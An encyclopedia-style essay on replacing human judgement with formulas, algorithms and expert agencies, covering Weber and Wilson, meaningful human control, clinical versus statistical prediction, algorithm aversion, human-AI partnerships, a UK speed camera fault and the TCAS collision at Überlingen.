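# Replacing human judgement with algorithms and expert administration

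## The case for machine judgement and the objection to it

Governments, hospitals, courts and firms make decisions about individual people, such as whether a patient needs treatment, whether a defendant goes home before trial, or how much benefit a family receives. Traditionally, a person with some authority looks at the case and judges it. Two other methods have taken over much of this work. Mechanised decision-making replaces a person's judgement of each case with a fixed procedure, which may be a formula on paper, a set of written rules or a model that a computer has fitted to past cases. In expert administration, the appointed staff of a specialist agency settle matters that elected bodies or the public would otherwise settle.

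A formula has no discretion, while an agency official may have a great deal. The formula replaces somebody's judgement of a case, and the agency replaces democratic deliberation, in which citizens or their representatives decide after exchanging reasons in public. But the two tend to arrive together, since an agency usually chooses the formula, pays for it and applies it. Defenders of both also give much the same reason, that trained or tested competence produces better decisions. Farrell and Fourcade (2023), in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, trace bureaucracy and machine learning to a common root, because both sort people into categories and then act on the categories.

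### Weber and Wilson

The comparison between an office and a machine is older than the computer. The German sociologist Max Weber drew it in *Economy and Society*, published after his death, in 1921/22 (Sager and Rosser 2021, *Weberian Bureaucracy*). Weber's ideal bureaucracy is a hierarchy of trained, salaried officials who apply general rules and keep files. He thought it had prevailed over older kinds of administration, such as government by local notables in their spare time, because it was quicker, more precise and, for complicated work, often cheaper. He likened its advantage to that of machine production over production by hand. He stressed calculability most. If officials decide by rule and "without regard for persons", a merchant can predict what the office will do and plan accordingly.

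Weber conceded in a footnote that a bureaucratic apparatus can get in the way of handling a single case as that case requires. He observed that people angrily rejected the picture of a judge as an automaton, with files and fees going in at the top and a verdict coming out at the bottom, and he suspected they were angry because a consistently bureaucratic justice would come fairly close to it. He also held that every bureaucratic act has reasons behind it that can be debated: either the official has applied a norm or he has weighed ends against means. A clerk's decision would meet that standard, but a trained model's may not. Farrell and Fourcade note that even specialists are often mystified by systems they designed themselves.

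Weber described how rule-bound administration works. A generation earlier, Woodrow Wilson, the future American president, had considered how it could fit with popular government. In *The Study of Administration* (1887), he argued that administrative questions are not political questions. Politics sets the tasks, and trained officials should carry them out without politicians meddling in their offices. The public, as "authoritative critic", should superintend general policy and keep out of daily detail, much as a householder leaves the oven to the cook.

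Wilson did not want officials to escape the public. He insisted that administration be "at all points sensitive to public opinion", and his means to that end was to give large powers to identifiable heads of departments. Power divided among many people, he argued, becomes obscure and therefore irresponsible, whereas the public can watch one official with wide discretion and bring him to book. (His case also rested on a low opinion of voters, whom he thought prejudiced and hard to instruct, the more so for their mixture of races and nationalities.)

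Both halves of Wilson's scheme are harder to apply when a formula does the official's work. The first half depends on separating general plans, which belong to politics, from special means, which belong to administration. Suppose a legislature tells an agency to pay benefits to people who cannot work, and the agency's contractor picks the score below which a claimant counts as able to work. That number determines who gets paid, even though it looks like a detail of method. The second half requires an official whom the public can find, but a formula may have a dozen part-authors in several organisations.

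### The two arguments

The case for the machine runs as follows.

1. People who judge cases one at a time make errors, because they get tired, because they treat like cases differently, and because they favour some people over others.
2. At a defined task, a machine makes fewer errors than the people who now do it.
3. Whoever is responsible for the task should use the method that makes fewer errors.
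4. So the machine should do the task.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Human weakness alone proves little, since a tired clerk may still do better than a bad formula. The argument also needs a human benchmark, which is the error rate of people who do the same task in the same conditions. Such comparisons exist for some tasks, and the crash rates of driverless taxis are among the best measured, but a result for one task does not carry over to another.

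The phrase "at a defined task" also matters, because nobody can count errors until somebody has said what a correct answer is. For many public decisions, the only standard available is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what one cares about. In an example from Farrell and Fourcade, a lender who wants to know whether an applicant will repay may end up looking at the average battery level of the applicant's phone. The ACLU, the American civil liberties organisation, draws on the legal realists of the early twentieth century to argue that no set of general rules can cover every circumstance, so applying them to a case of any complexity takes judgement, whether by a computer, a bureaucracy or a judge. If so, the machine's designers exercised that judgement in advance, for cases they had not seen.

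This is where the objection starts.

1. People choose the machine's aim, the data it works from and the threshold at which its output becomes a decision.
2. If they choose badly, the machine repeats their mistake in every case the choice affects. So some errors have moved to these people and have not gone away.
3. The public had ways to correct the official who judged cases in person. It often has no such hold on the people who design, supply and supervise the machine.
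4. So a lower error rate at the task does not settle whether the machine should do it.

A relocated error is a mistake that moves from the original decision-maker to whoever designs, feeds, authorises or supervises the machine. Engineers are familiar with the idea. Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London who studied the automatic control of industrial processes, pointed out that designers who regard the operator as unreliable and try to eliminate him can be a major source of operating problems. They also leave him an arbitrary collection of tasks that they could not think how to automate. She admitted that good figures were scarce, because people who had collected them were reluctant to publish. USENIX's *ACME*, a conference slide from 2002, adds that design errors are harder to detect and fix than the operator errors they replace. The slide's claim is an assertion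 rather than a measurement, but it has a plausible mechanism, which some invented numbers can illustrate.

In a hypothetical office, each clerk gets 5 cases in 100 wrong, more or less at random. A formula gets only 2 in 100 wrong, but always for claimants with some unusual feature, such as two part-time jobs. The formula is better overall, but a claimant with two jobs had a 95 per cent chance of a correct decision from a clerk and has none from the formula. If she appeals, a second clerk looking at the case afresh would probably catch the first one's mistake, while a second run of the formula would return the same answer. This doesn't refute the case for the formula, which still makes fewer errors. Somebody who notices the fault can also correct it for every claimant at once, which is impossible with clerks, but the gain depends on somebody noticing it.

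The objection's third premise is political and concerns who can notice a problem and insist on a change. Critics such as Matthew Crawford, in his 2019 American Affairs essay *Algorithmic Governance and Political Legitimacy*, extend it into a claim about legitimacy, an authority's right to decide as distinct from its power to do so. Farrell and Fourcade make a more modest claim. People who know how an institution has classified them can dispute the category or organise against it, and the institution may then change it. Their example is American lending, where until the 1970s lenders openly used sex, race and neighbourhood to decide who could borrow, and anyone who looked at a map could see which districts they had ruled out. Individual credit scores came in after the law forbade this. The scores avoid blatant discrimination, but they make the remaining disparities harder to see and to fight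 collectively.

A defender of machine judgement might reply that this example shouldn't be given too much weight, since the injustice of the maps was visible and still lasted for decades. Farrell and Fourcade grant that democracies often ignored inconvenient complaints, above all from marginalised groups. So the loss is real only where complaining used to work, and that has to be established case by case.

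### What rational control requires

Both arguments could be sound. A machine might make fewer errors than the people it replaced and still leave nobody able to correct the errors that remain. To tell a good replacement from a bad one, we need to know what it means for people to stay in control of a decision they no longer make.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offer an account of such control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, written for the debate on autonomous weapons. Many states had agreed that humans must keep "meaningful human control", but nobody had spelled out what that meant. They argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough, because the person may do nothing more than press a button by reflex when a light comes on. The power to override what the machine recommends or does is not enough either if the person lacks the information to use it.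 They distinguish causal control from "rational control". Someone acting under a potent drug or a phobia has causal control, since his mind does cause his movements, but he lacks rational control, because he would do the same thing whatever reasons he had against it.

Their account has two conditions. The first is **tracking**: the system must respond to the human reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They take the idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which tests a belief by asking what the believer would have thought had things been otherwise. Applied to a method for finding out whether something is the case, the test has two parts:

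- if it were not the case, the method would not report that it was;
- if it were the case, the method would report that it was.

Their example of a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies shows why the condition includes the word "would". The program sorted new pictures without a mistake. But most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and the program had learned to detect snow. It was not tracking wolves, and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. This result is awkward for the case for machines, because the second premise relies on just this sort of evidence, a low error rate on the cases tried so far. The condition does not require perfection, however, so a system that works with probabilities can meet it if it is reliable enough for its purpose.

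The second condition is **tracing**. At least one person who designs or uses the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits well but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that they will answer for it but overestimate what it can do. Nobody meets both requirements, and the result is a responsibility gap, which Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, describes as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

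The account leaves open two questions that matter for public decisions. It does not specify whose reasons a system must track, which might be the operator's, the designer's or the legislature's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under full human control and still serve a bad end, as when a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. Tracing also does not require anyone to explain a decision to the person it affects, so someone inside the organisation may understand the system perfectly and tell the claimant nothing. Rational control over public decisions therefore needs a somewhat fuller definition. The procedure must serve a stated aim and respond to the relevant facts, and the people accountable for it must be able to explain and correct it.

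Four questions follow, which one can put to any particular replacement.

1. Who set the aim? (Tracking presupposes an answer and does not supply one.)
2. How does the machine's accuracy compare with that of the human it replaced, at the same task and in the same conditions?
3. Where did the errors go, and who found them?
4. Could the people affected get reasons and a correction?

### A speed camera

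A speed camera is about the simplest machine for testing both the case and the objection. It replaces a police officer's judgement that a car was going too fast, and it measures speed well. Officials chose the limit, based on a view of how to trade safety against journey times. A driver who thinks 40 miles per hour is absurd on an empty road disagrees with that choice, not with the camera's measurement.

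Some English motorways and major roads have speed limits that change during the day and are shown on electronic signs. In December 2025 National Highways, the public body that runs these roads, apologised in *Fix being rolled out after variable speed camera anomaly* (2025) for a fault that had left speed cameras lagging behind the signs. The delay was around ten seconds, according to Carwow's *Speed camera glitch*. In an example from the law firm Irwin Mitchell's *Camera Says Yes, Computer Says No!* (2025), the sign changes from 40 to 50 mph, a driver speeds up to 50, and the camera, still set to 40, records an offence. The camera measures the car's speed correctly but compares it with a limit that no longer applies.

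The UK Government told Parliament that this had happened about 2,650 times since 2021, out of some 6 million activations of the affected cameras. That is roughly one in 2,300, which may well be better than officers at the roadside could manage. But the figure counts only one kind of error, and a proper comparison would need the officers' error rate on the same roads.

The errors now arose in the link between two pieces of equipment, and so with whoever specified and tested that link. The government dates the problem to an upgrade of the cameras. The errors were easy to miss because there were fewer than two a day nationwide. *Government Confirms National Speed Camera Glitch* reports that the fault came to light after a motorist successfully challenged a speeding charge, and that National Highways confirmed it as a national problem in October 2025. If that is right, finding the fault took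 about four years and somebody outside the system. The government then ordered an investigation into National Highways, according to Trans.info's *UK speed camera error*.

Drivers could at least get reasons, because a speeding charge is based on a speed, a limit, a place and a time, and a motorist can dispute any of these without knowing how the camera works. Correction came late but was fairly complete. National Highways promised to contact those affected, and Carwow reports that they would get their money back and have the penalty points removed from their licences. A refund would not have put things right for anyone who had lost a licence or a job in the meantime.

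## Statistical formulas against clinicians and other experts

Psychologists were studying whether formulas could match trained professionals at their own work before most offices had a computer. Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota who also treated patients, defined the question in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*.

When an expert and a formula have the same facts about a person, such as test scores, a work history and an interviewer's rating, which better predicts what the person will do? *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) defines the clinical method as thinking the facts over informally, and perhaps discussing them with colleagues, to reach a prediction. The mechanical method uses an equation or another fixed procedure. The methods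 differ in how they combine the facts, not in how the facts were gathered, so a formula's inputs can include human impressions, such as the interviewer's rating.

A fair comparison has four steps.

1. Researchers collect cases whose outcomes they know or will learn, such as prisoners who have left on parole.
2. Experts predict each outcome from the file, without knowing what happened.
3. The formula predicts the same outcomes from comparable information. Its weights must come from other cases, because weights that fit one sample closely always do somewhat worse on the next.
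4. The researchers score both sets of predictions against what happened.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) recounts that Meehl found 20 studies comparing statistical formulas with experts, on subjects from academic performance to parole violations, and that the formulas did better. Meehl also had to persuade his profession that there was a real question to answer, and Grove (2005), in *Clinical versus statistical prediction*, counts that argument among Meehl's main contributions.

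Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled 136 comparisons concerning human health and behaviour and found the mechanical method about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, it did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, while the experts did substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent. Meehl, however, wrote in a later preface to his book that no more than 5 per cent of the 136 favoured the clinician (quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*).

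The formulas' average lead of 10 per cent is modest, and in around half of the studies the two methods performed about equally well. But a formula costs almost nothing to run, so matching the experts is a good result. The experts also did worse relative to the formulas when they had interview material, which is the opposite of what most interviewers would expect.

### How good the formula has to be

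Dawes (1979) argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that a formula doesn't have to be very good to predict better than experts. Most formulas in this literature are linear models, which multiply each fact by a weight and add up the results. A statistician normally fits the weights by choosing those that best match past outcomes. Dawes, a psychologist then at the University of Oregon, called a model "improper" if its weights came from anywhere else, such as intuition or a decision to count everything equally.

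His main example came from his own department, where teachers had rated 111 graduate students from 5 (outstanding) down to 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty). The formulas predicted these ratings from three facts in each student's application, namely the score on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), the undergraduate grade point average (GPA) and the selectivity of the undergraduate college. Predictions were judged by their correlation with the ratings, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. The admissions committee's judgements had a correlation of .19. A formula with fitted weights reached .38 on students who had not been used to fit it, and a formula with equal weights reached .48.

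The committee's correlation is based on only 23 of the 111 students, because the committee had changed its rating scale from year to year. With so few students, the true correlation could easily be zero or above .5. The department also had ratings only for students it had admitted. Because the committee had already rejected the applicants it thought weak, its scores vary less among the admitted students, which lowers its correlation. Neither problem much affects the surprising comparison, which is between the two formulas.

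A worked example shows why equal weights do so well. The figures are invented, except for the GRE scores and grades of the first two applicants, which Dawes uses to show how hard it is to compare such people by eye. The average applicant has a GRE score of 650, a GPA of 3.5 and a college with a selectivity of 3. The standard deviations (roughly, the typical distances from the average) are 50, 0.2 and 1. To standardise a score, one subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation. Without this step, the GRE would dominate the total, because GRE scores differ by tens of points and GPAs by tenths of a point.

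| Applicant | GRE | GPA | College | Equal weights (average) | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 750 → +2.0 | 3.3 → −1.0 | 3 → 0.0 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Ben | 680 → +0.6 | 3.7 → +1.0 | 4 → +1.0 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Cal | 620 → −0.6 | 3.4 → −0.5 | 2 → −1.0 | −0.70 | −0.40 |

Now suppose that the three predictors correlate .4, .3 and .2 with later success, and .2 with one another. The correlation between an equally weighted sum and success is the total of the three correlations divided by the standard deviation of the sum:

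(0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2) / √(3 + 6 × 0.2) = 0.9 / 2.05 = 0.44

The best possible weights for these figures are about 0.34, 0.21 and 0.09, which produce the last column of the table. The GRE then counts nearly four times as much as the college, yet the correlation rises only to 0.47. Both methods rank the applicants in the same order, although Ann and Ben are so close under the fitted weights that a small change would swap them.

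In practice nobody knows the best weights, so statisticians estimate them from a sample. The estimates partly reflect chance features of that sample, which can easily lose more accuracy than the 0.03 the best weights would add. Dawes advises having 15 or 20 past cases for each predictor before expecting fitted weights to beat equal ones on new cases.

Someone still has to choose a formula's predictors and know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, and experts are hard to replace in that role. Dawes describes a study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded a set of features and rated the overall severity of each case. Their ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived. A formula using the features they had recorded did predict survival, so the doctors had identified useful features but failed to combine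 them well.

The choice of weights can matter a great deal when there is no outcome to check them against. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new handgun bullet, and the American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. The researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and separately asked ballistics experts to rate each bullet on those qualities, which were stopping effectiveness, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. The policymakers could not agree on how to weight these qualities, so the researchers weighted them equally. The highest-scoring bullet stopped people better than the old one and injured them less, and the city council accepted it.

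Dawes presents this as another success for equal weights. The division of labour was sensible, with politicians choosing the aims and experts supplying the facts, much as Woodrow Wilson had wanted. But Dawes concedes in a footnote that for eight of the bullets, no other bullet was both more effective and less harmful, and that any system of weights would have picked one of these eight. The choice among them depended on how much an officer's safety should count against a suspect's injury. Past data could not have settled that question, and equal weights were a political compromise.

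### A model of the judge

Some formulas are built without any data on outcomes. A researcher asks an expert to rate a large number of files, fits a linear model to the ratings, and then uses the model in the expert's place. Psychologists call this bootstrapping. The model is usually more accurate than the expert. When Lewis Goldberg modelled 29 clinical psychologists who were using a personality test to distinguish neurosis from psychosis, 26 of the models were more accurate than the psychologist they were based on.

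The usual explanation for why a model fitted to an expert's ratings predicts better than the expert is that the model is consistent. An expert has a policy, such as giving most weight to grades and a little to the interview, but applies it unevenly because he may be tired or the previous file may have been exceptionally strong. The model applies the same policy to every case. Suppose the expert's policy, applied perfectly, would correlate .40 with the outcome. If half of the variation in his actual ratings is noise, their correlation with the outcome falls to .40 × √0.5, or about .28, while the model's correlation is still .40.

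Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan then replaced the expert's weights with random ones, keeping only the direction of each predictor's effect. They averaged the results of ten thousand such models for each study. The table gives the correlations with the true outcome.

| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
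| Neurosis or psychosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Student grades (Illinois judges) | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Student grades (Oregon judges) | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later ratings by teachers | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
| Values of drawn ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | – |

The random models did about as well as the models of the judges, so nearly all of the gain from bootstrapping comes from applying some reasonable policy every time. Bootstrapping therefore does not prove that experts have a wise policy but apply it badly. Fitted weights clearly beat equal weights only in the first row, which fits the rule about sample size, since that study had 861 patients and 11 test scores, or 78 patients per predictor.

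Robert Libby found one apparent exception to bootstrapping when he asked 43 bank loan officers which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers classified 74 per cent of the firms correctly, and statistical models of their judgements classified 72 per cent correctly. After correcting for some badly skewed financial ratios, Goldberg found that 72 per cent of the models were more accurate than the officers they were based on. The ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities would alone have classified 80 per cent of the firms correctly.

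A university vice-president told Dawes that the researchers might have chosen poor experts. Dawes replied that 25 years of looking had turned up no outstanding judges. Only 5 of Goldberg's 29 psychologists beat even the equally weighted model, and none beat the fitted one.

### Broken legs

Meehl himself raised the best-known objection to relying on formulas. In his example, a formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday, because he nearly always does. A colleague knows that the professor broke his leg on Thursday. The colleague should ignore the formula, which has no term for broken legs because hardly anybody in the data had one. Such rare but decisive facts turn up in every profession, and no list of predictors will cover them all.

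It seems that experts should use the formula and overrule it when they spot a broken leg, but this works only if they don't think they see one too often. Take a hypothetical formula that gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases right. Two of its 20 mistakes involve a genuine broken leg, and an expert corrects both, raising the score to 82. But suppose she also overrules the formula in ten other cases that merely looked unusual. The formula was right in about eight of those, so she spoils eight correct answers and fixes two wrong ones, and the score falls to about 76. Overruling the formula helps only if it is wrong more often than right in the cases she picks, and such cases are hard to pick when the formula is decent. The same applies to judges who depart from risk scores in bail hearings.

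The evidence suggests that experts override formulas too often. Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed it in *Science* in 1989 and concluded that clinicians who were free to depart from a formula introduced more errors than they corrected. Experience does not necessarily solve the problem, because the feedback is poor. People remember the exceptions who proved the formula wrong. Dawes adds that a decision can bring about the result that seems to confirm it. A waiter who expects some customers to tip badly serves them carelessly and gets a bad tip. An admissions officer who admits a favourite with low scores never finds out how the applicant she rejected would have done, and that applicant might have been just as talented.

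The colleague was still right about the professor's leg, and a rule forbidding all overrides would have been silly in that case. In cases that deserve an override, the new fact settles the matter almost by itself, anyone can verify it, and it is immediately clear why the formula missed it. An impression that a candidate interviewed badly meets none of these tests.

### What happens when people see a formula err

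Even a superior formula doesn't help if people refuse to follow it. Dawes knew of a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor that adopted Goldberg's formula for telling neurosis from psychosis, then dropped it on the grounds that it made obvious errors, even though it made fewer of them than the hospital's psychologists did.

Dietvorst and colleagues tested this reaction in five experiments. In the first, 361 people in a university laboratory played business school admissions officers. They used eight facts about each of a series of real past students to forecast how the student had done relative to classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts. Some participants first saw the results of 15 practice forecasts by the model, some saw the results of their own, some saw both and some saw neither. Each participant then chose whether their bonuses would depend on the model's next ten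 forecasts or their own.

Every participant should have chosen the model, because its forecasts correlated .53 with the outcome, compared with .16 for the participants' own. In a second task, ranking American states by their number of departing airline passengers, the correlations were .92 and .69. But participants who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen the human's record. Of those who had seen both, 83 per cent had watched the model do better than the human. Seeing a person make larger mistakes did not reliably reduce confidence in the person.

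High expectations may be part of the reason. In one of the airline experiments, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6. They expected a human to get about 17, and the human got 2.

The participants' decision to drop the model is hard to defend, because they had seen a fair sample of both the model's record and the human's, and the model's typical error was smaller. Without such evidence, dropping a formula after a bad error might be prudent. A formula's mistake can be a sign of a fault that will recur in every similar case, as with the claimant who has two part-time jobs, whereas a person's mistake may be a lapse.

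*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found in six experiments that ordinary people give more weight to advice when they think it comes from an algorithm than when they think it comes from a person. This is compatible with the earlier experiments, in which participants who had not yet seen the model perform also had more confidence in it than in the human. People seem to favour algorithms at first and turn against them after seeing them make mistakes. Logg and colleagues also found that experienced forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. This finding is more relevant to hospitals and courts than laboratory results from students.

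Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey report in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Allowing small adjustments may therefore be an easy way to get formulas into use. Keeping the adjustments small reduces the harm when people wrongly believe a case is an exception to the formula, but it also limits how far they can correct the forecast when the case is one.

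### Outcomes that nobody predicts well

A formula that beats an expert may still predict poorly if the expert does little better than chance. A university dean once told Dawes that the formula's correlation with later ratings was only .4 and the committee's .2, and that "twice nothing is nothing". Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation it accounts for, so the formula accounted for 16 per cent and the committee for 4. Dawes thought 16 per cent remarkable, given how much of a career depends on luck, and saw no reason to think a better method could predict the rest.

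Forty years later, a much larger test supported his conclusion. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik and colleagues (2020) gave researchers data from a study that had followed several thousand American children and their families since birth. A total of 160 teams built models to predict six later outcomes, including the child's school grades and whether the family would be evicted. Every team had thousands of facts about each family, and many used modern machine learning. The organisers withheld the true outcomes for some families and scored every model against them.

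The best models were not very accurate. They accounted for about a fifth of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about a twentieth in the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a simple benchmark with four predictors. Salganik and colleagues found that the size of the errors depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the technique, so different techniques tended to fail on the same families. To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families in depth for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024). They conclude that the sources of unpredictability they found may apply well beyond this study.

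Only 6 per cent of the families in the data used to build the models were evicted, according to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, a paper on how to measure predictive accuracy. Someone who predicted that no family would be evicted would therefore be right about 94 per cent of the time, but would not help anyone trying to prevent evictions. An official reading a sales brochure could easily miss this kind of weakness.

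No social workers made predictions for the families in the challenge, so its results can't be compared with human judgement. They give no reason to think that people would have done better, and Meehl's literature suggests that people would have done worse. But the results do undermine the assumption that a formula more accurate than a caseworker is accurate enough to act on. If people and formulas both predict poorly, an agency may do better to offer help to every family than to use predictions to choose among them.

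### People and AI together

One compromise is to give the expert the machine's answer and let her decide. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments on such partnerships in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024). The partnerships generally did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the better partner working alone, with the losses in tasks that involved making a decision. Adding the AI helped when people were more accurate than it was, but adding a person to a more accurate AI made the results worse. This pattern would be expected if people cannot reliably tell when to defer, and it extends the broken-leg problem from formulas to AI.

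These experiments dated from 2020 to 2023, and most used AI that did a single narrow task. Trials with general language models have had somewhat better results. Ethan Goh and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 on 92 doctors who decided how to manage patients described in written cases. Those who could use GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than those with conventional resources. They scored about the same as GPT-4 alone, so adding a doctor to the model brought no measurable gain.

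Written cases leave out much of medicine, but a 2025 study by OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, covered nearly 40,000 real visits. The software ran in the background and alerted clinicians to possible mistakes, and the clinicians decided what to do. Independent doctors who reviewed the records found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors among clinicians who had the software. OpenAI had an interest in the result, and fewer errors in the records do not necessarily mean healthier patients. Still, the arrangement is promising because clinicians form their own view first and reconsider it only when there is a specific reason to, so they do not have to guess when the software is wrong.

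### When formulas win

Formulas do best where the same kind of case comes up often. Analysts can use the past cases to fit, or at least check, the formula's weights, and the formula avoids human inconsistency, which does the most harm when decisions are repeated. A formula has neither advantage in a decision that a government makes once, such as whether to go to war.

The relation between the predictors and the outcome also has to stay the same. Dawes found that linear models work well when a higher score on each predictor goes with a better outcome, whatever the other scores are. But this may change after the formula is built. If a university announces that it will admit students by GRE score, applicants will pay for coaching, and the score may become a worse measure of their ability. The formula cannot detect such a change, so someone has to keep comparing its predictions with actual outcomes.

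That requires a recorded outcome that is worth predicting. Parole boards learn whether a prisoner was arrested again, which is not the same as whether he committed a crime. Dawes's Oregon formula predicted how teachers would later rate their students. He reasonably defended this choice by arguing that teachers' impressions largely decide what job a graduate gets. But if the teachers had underrated women, for example, a formula that predicted their ratings perfectly would have underrated women too, and its accuracy score would not have shown the bias.

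## Aircraft systems that warn pilots or take the controls

Pilots on a collision course may have half a minute to act, so designers have to decide in advance how much authority the aircraft's computer will have. On airliners, a collision-avoidance system issues instructions to climb or descend, and the pilots carry them out. Some fighter jets have a system that takes the controls for a few seconds to avoid hitting the ground, though the pilot can override it. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software repeatedly pushed the nose down by itself, and Boeing had not told the crew of the first 737 MAX to crash that the software existed.

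### How TCAS works

Airliners use the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS. After two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, airlines and regulators began looking for a last resort for when air traffic controllers fail to keep aircraft apart. The version now on large airliners, TCAS II, works independently of the controllers. About once a second, it sends a radio signal to nearby aircraft's transponders (the devices that answer ground radar) and uses the replies to calculate each aircraft's distance and altitude.

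The calculation is mainly about time. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, gives the formula in its booklet on the system:

seconds to closest approach = distance in nautical miles ÷ closing speed in knots × 3,600

Two airliners flying straight at each other at 450 knots have a closing speed of 900 knots. If they are 10 nautical miles apart, they will meet in 10 ÷ 900 × 3,600 = 40 seconds. TCAS also estimates the time until two aircraft reach the same height, by dividing the vertical gap by the rate at which it is shrinking. It normally raises an alert only if both times are short, so an aircraft that will cross 5,000 feet overhead does not trigger one.

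There are two kinds of alert. A traffic advisory, in which a recorded voice calls "Traffic, traffic", prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft. A resolution advisory is an instruction, such as "Climb, climb". The warning time depends on altitude.

| Altitude in feet | Traffic advisory (seconds before closest approach) | Instruction (seconds before closest approach) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 above ground | 20 | none |
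| 1,000 to 2,350 above ground | 25 | 15 |
| 2,350 to 5,000 | 30 | 20 |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 40 | 25 |
| 10,000 to 20,000 | 45 | 30 |
| Above 20,000 | 48 | 35 |

At cruising height, the two airliners in the example would get the traffic advisory when they were 12 nautical miles apart and the instruction at 8.75. At 10 miles, the crews would have been looking for each other for eight seconds and would get the instruction five seconds later.

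The formula can overstate the time left when one aircraft drifts slowly towards another. Two aircraft a mile apart and closing at 20 knots have three minutes by the formula, but a slight turn could bring them together much sooner. So the designers added a minimum distance. At cruising height, an aircraft within 1.1 nautical miles and at a similar altitude triggers an instruction however slowly it approaches.

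If both aircraft carry TCAS II, their computers exchange messages so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other gets an instruction to descend.

Longer warning times would give more protection but also more false alarms. The FAA and the airlines rejected several earlier designs because they would have caused so many unnecessary alarms near busy airports that crews would have stopped trusting them. According to the FAA's safety studies, TCAS II should prevent more than 90% of the near mid-air collisions that would happen without it, but it should also cause some. These estimates assume that pilots respond as the designers expected.

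### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing courses near Überlingen in southern Germany. The Tupolev was carrying 60 passengers and nine crew from Moscow to Barcelona, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, and the Boeing had two pilots. A controller at Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, was responsible for both aircraft. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

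- 50 seconds before the collision, both crews heard "Traffic, traffic".
- At 43 seconds, the controller told the Tupolev to descend.
- At 36 seconds, the Tupolev's crew got a TCAS instruction to climb, and the Boeing's crew got one to descend.
- At 29 seconds, the controller repeated his instruction.
- At 8 seconds, the Tupolev's crew got a TCAS instruction to climb faster. They were still descending.
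- The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people died.

The transcript in the BFU appendix shows that the Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction. One of them pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, and the commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. They followed the controller, while the Boeing's crew followed a TCAS instruction to descend, so both aircraft descended.

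Either instruction to the Tupolev could have worked. If the Boeing had stayed level, the controller's order would have taken the Tupolev safely below it. But he did not know the Boeing had begun to descend, because TCAS sent him nothing and the Boeing's crew reported their descent by radio only in the last fifteen seconds.

Overruling TCAS is a different problem from the professor's broken leg. An expert who wrongly overrules a clinical formula spoils one prediction, but a pilot who departs from a TCAS instruction also makes the other crew's instruction dangerous, because each is safe only if both crews comply. The pilot also has no time to check the instruction. Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that if a computer makes a decision because it is faster than a person, or can take in more information, the person cannot check the decision in real time. The Tupolev's commander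 could at most have decided beforehand whether to obey TCAS or the controller.

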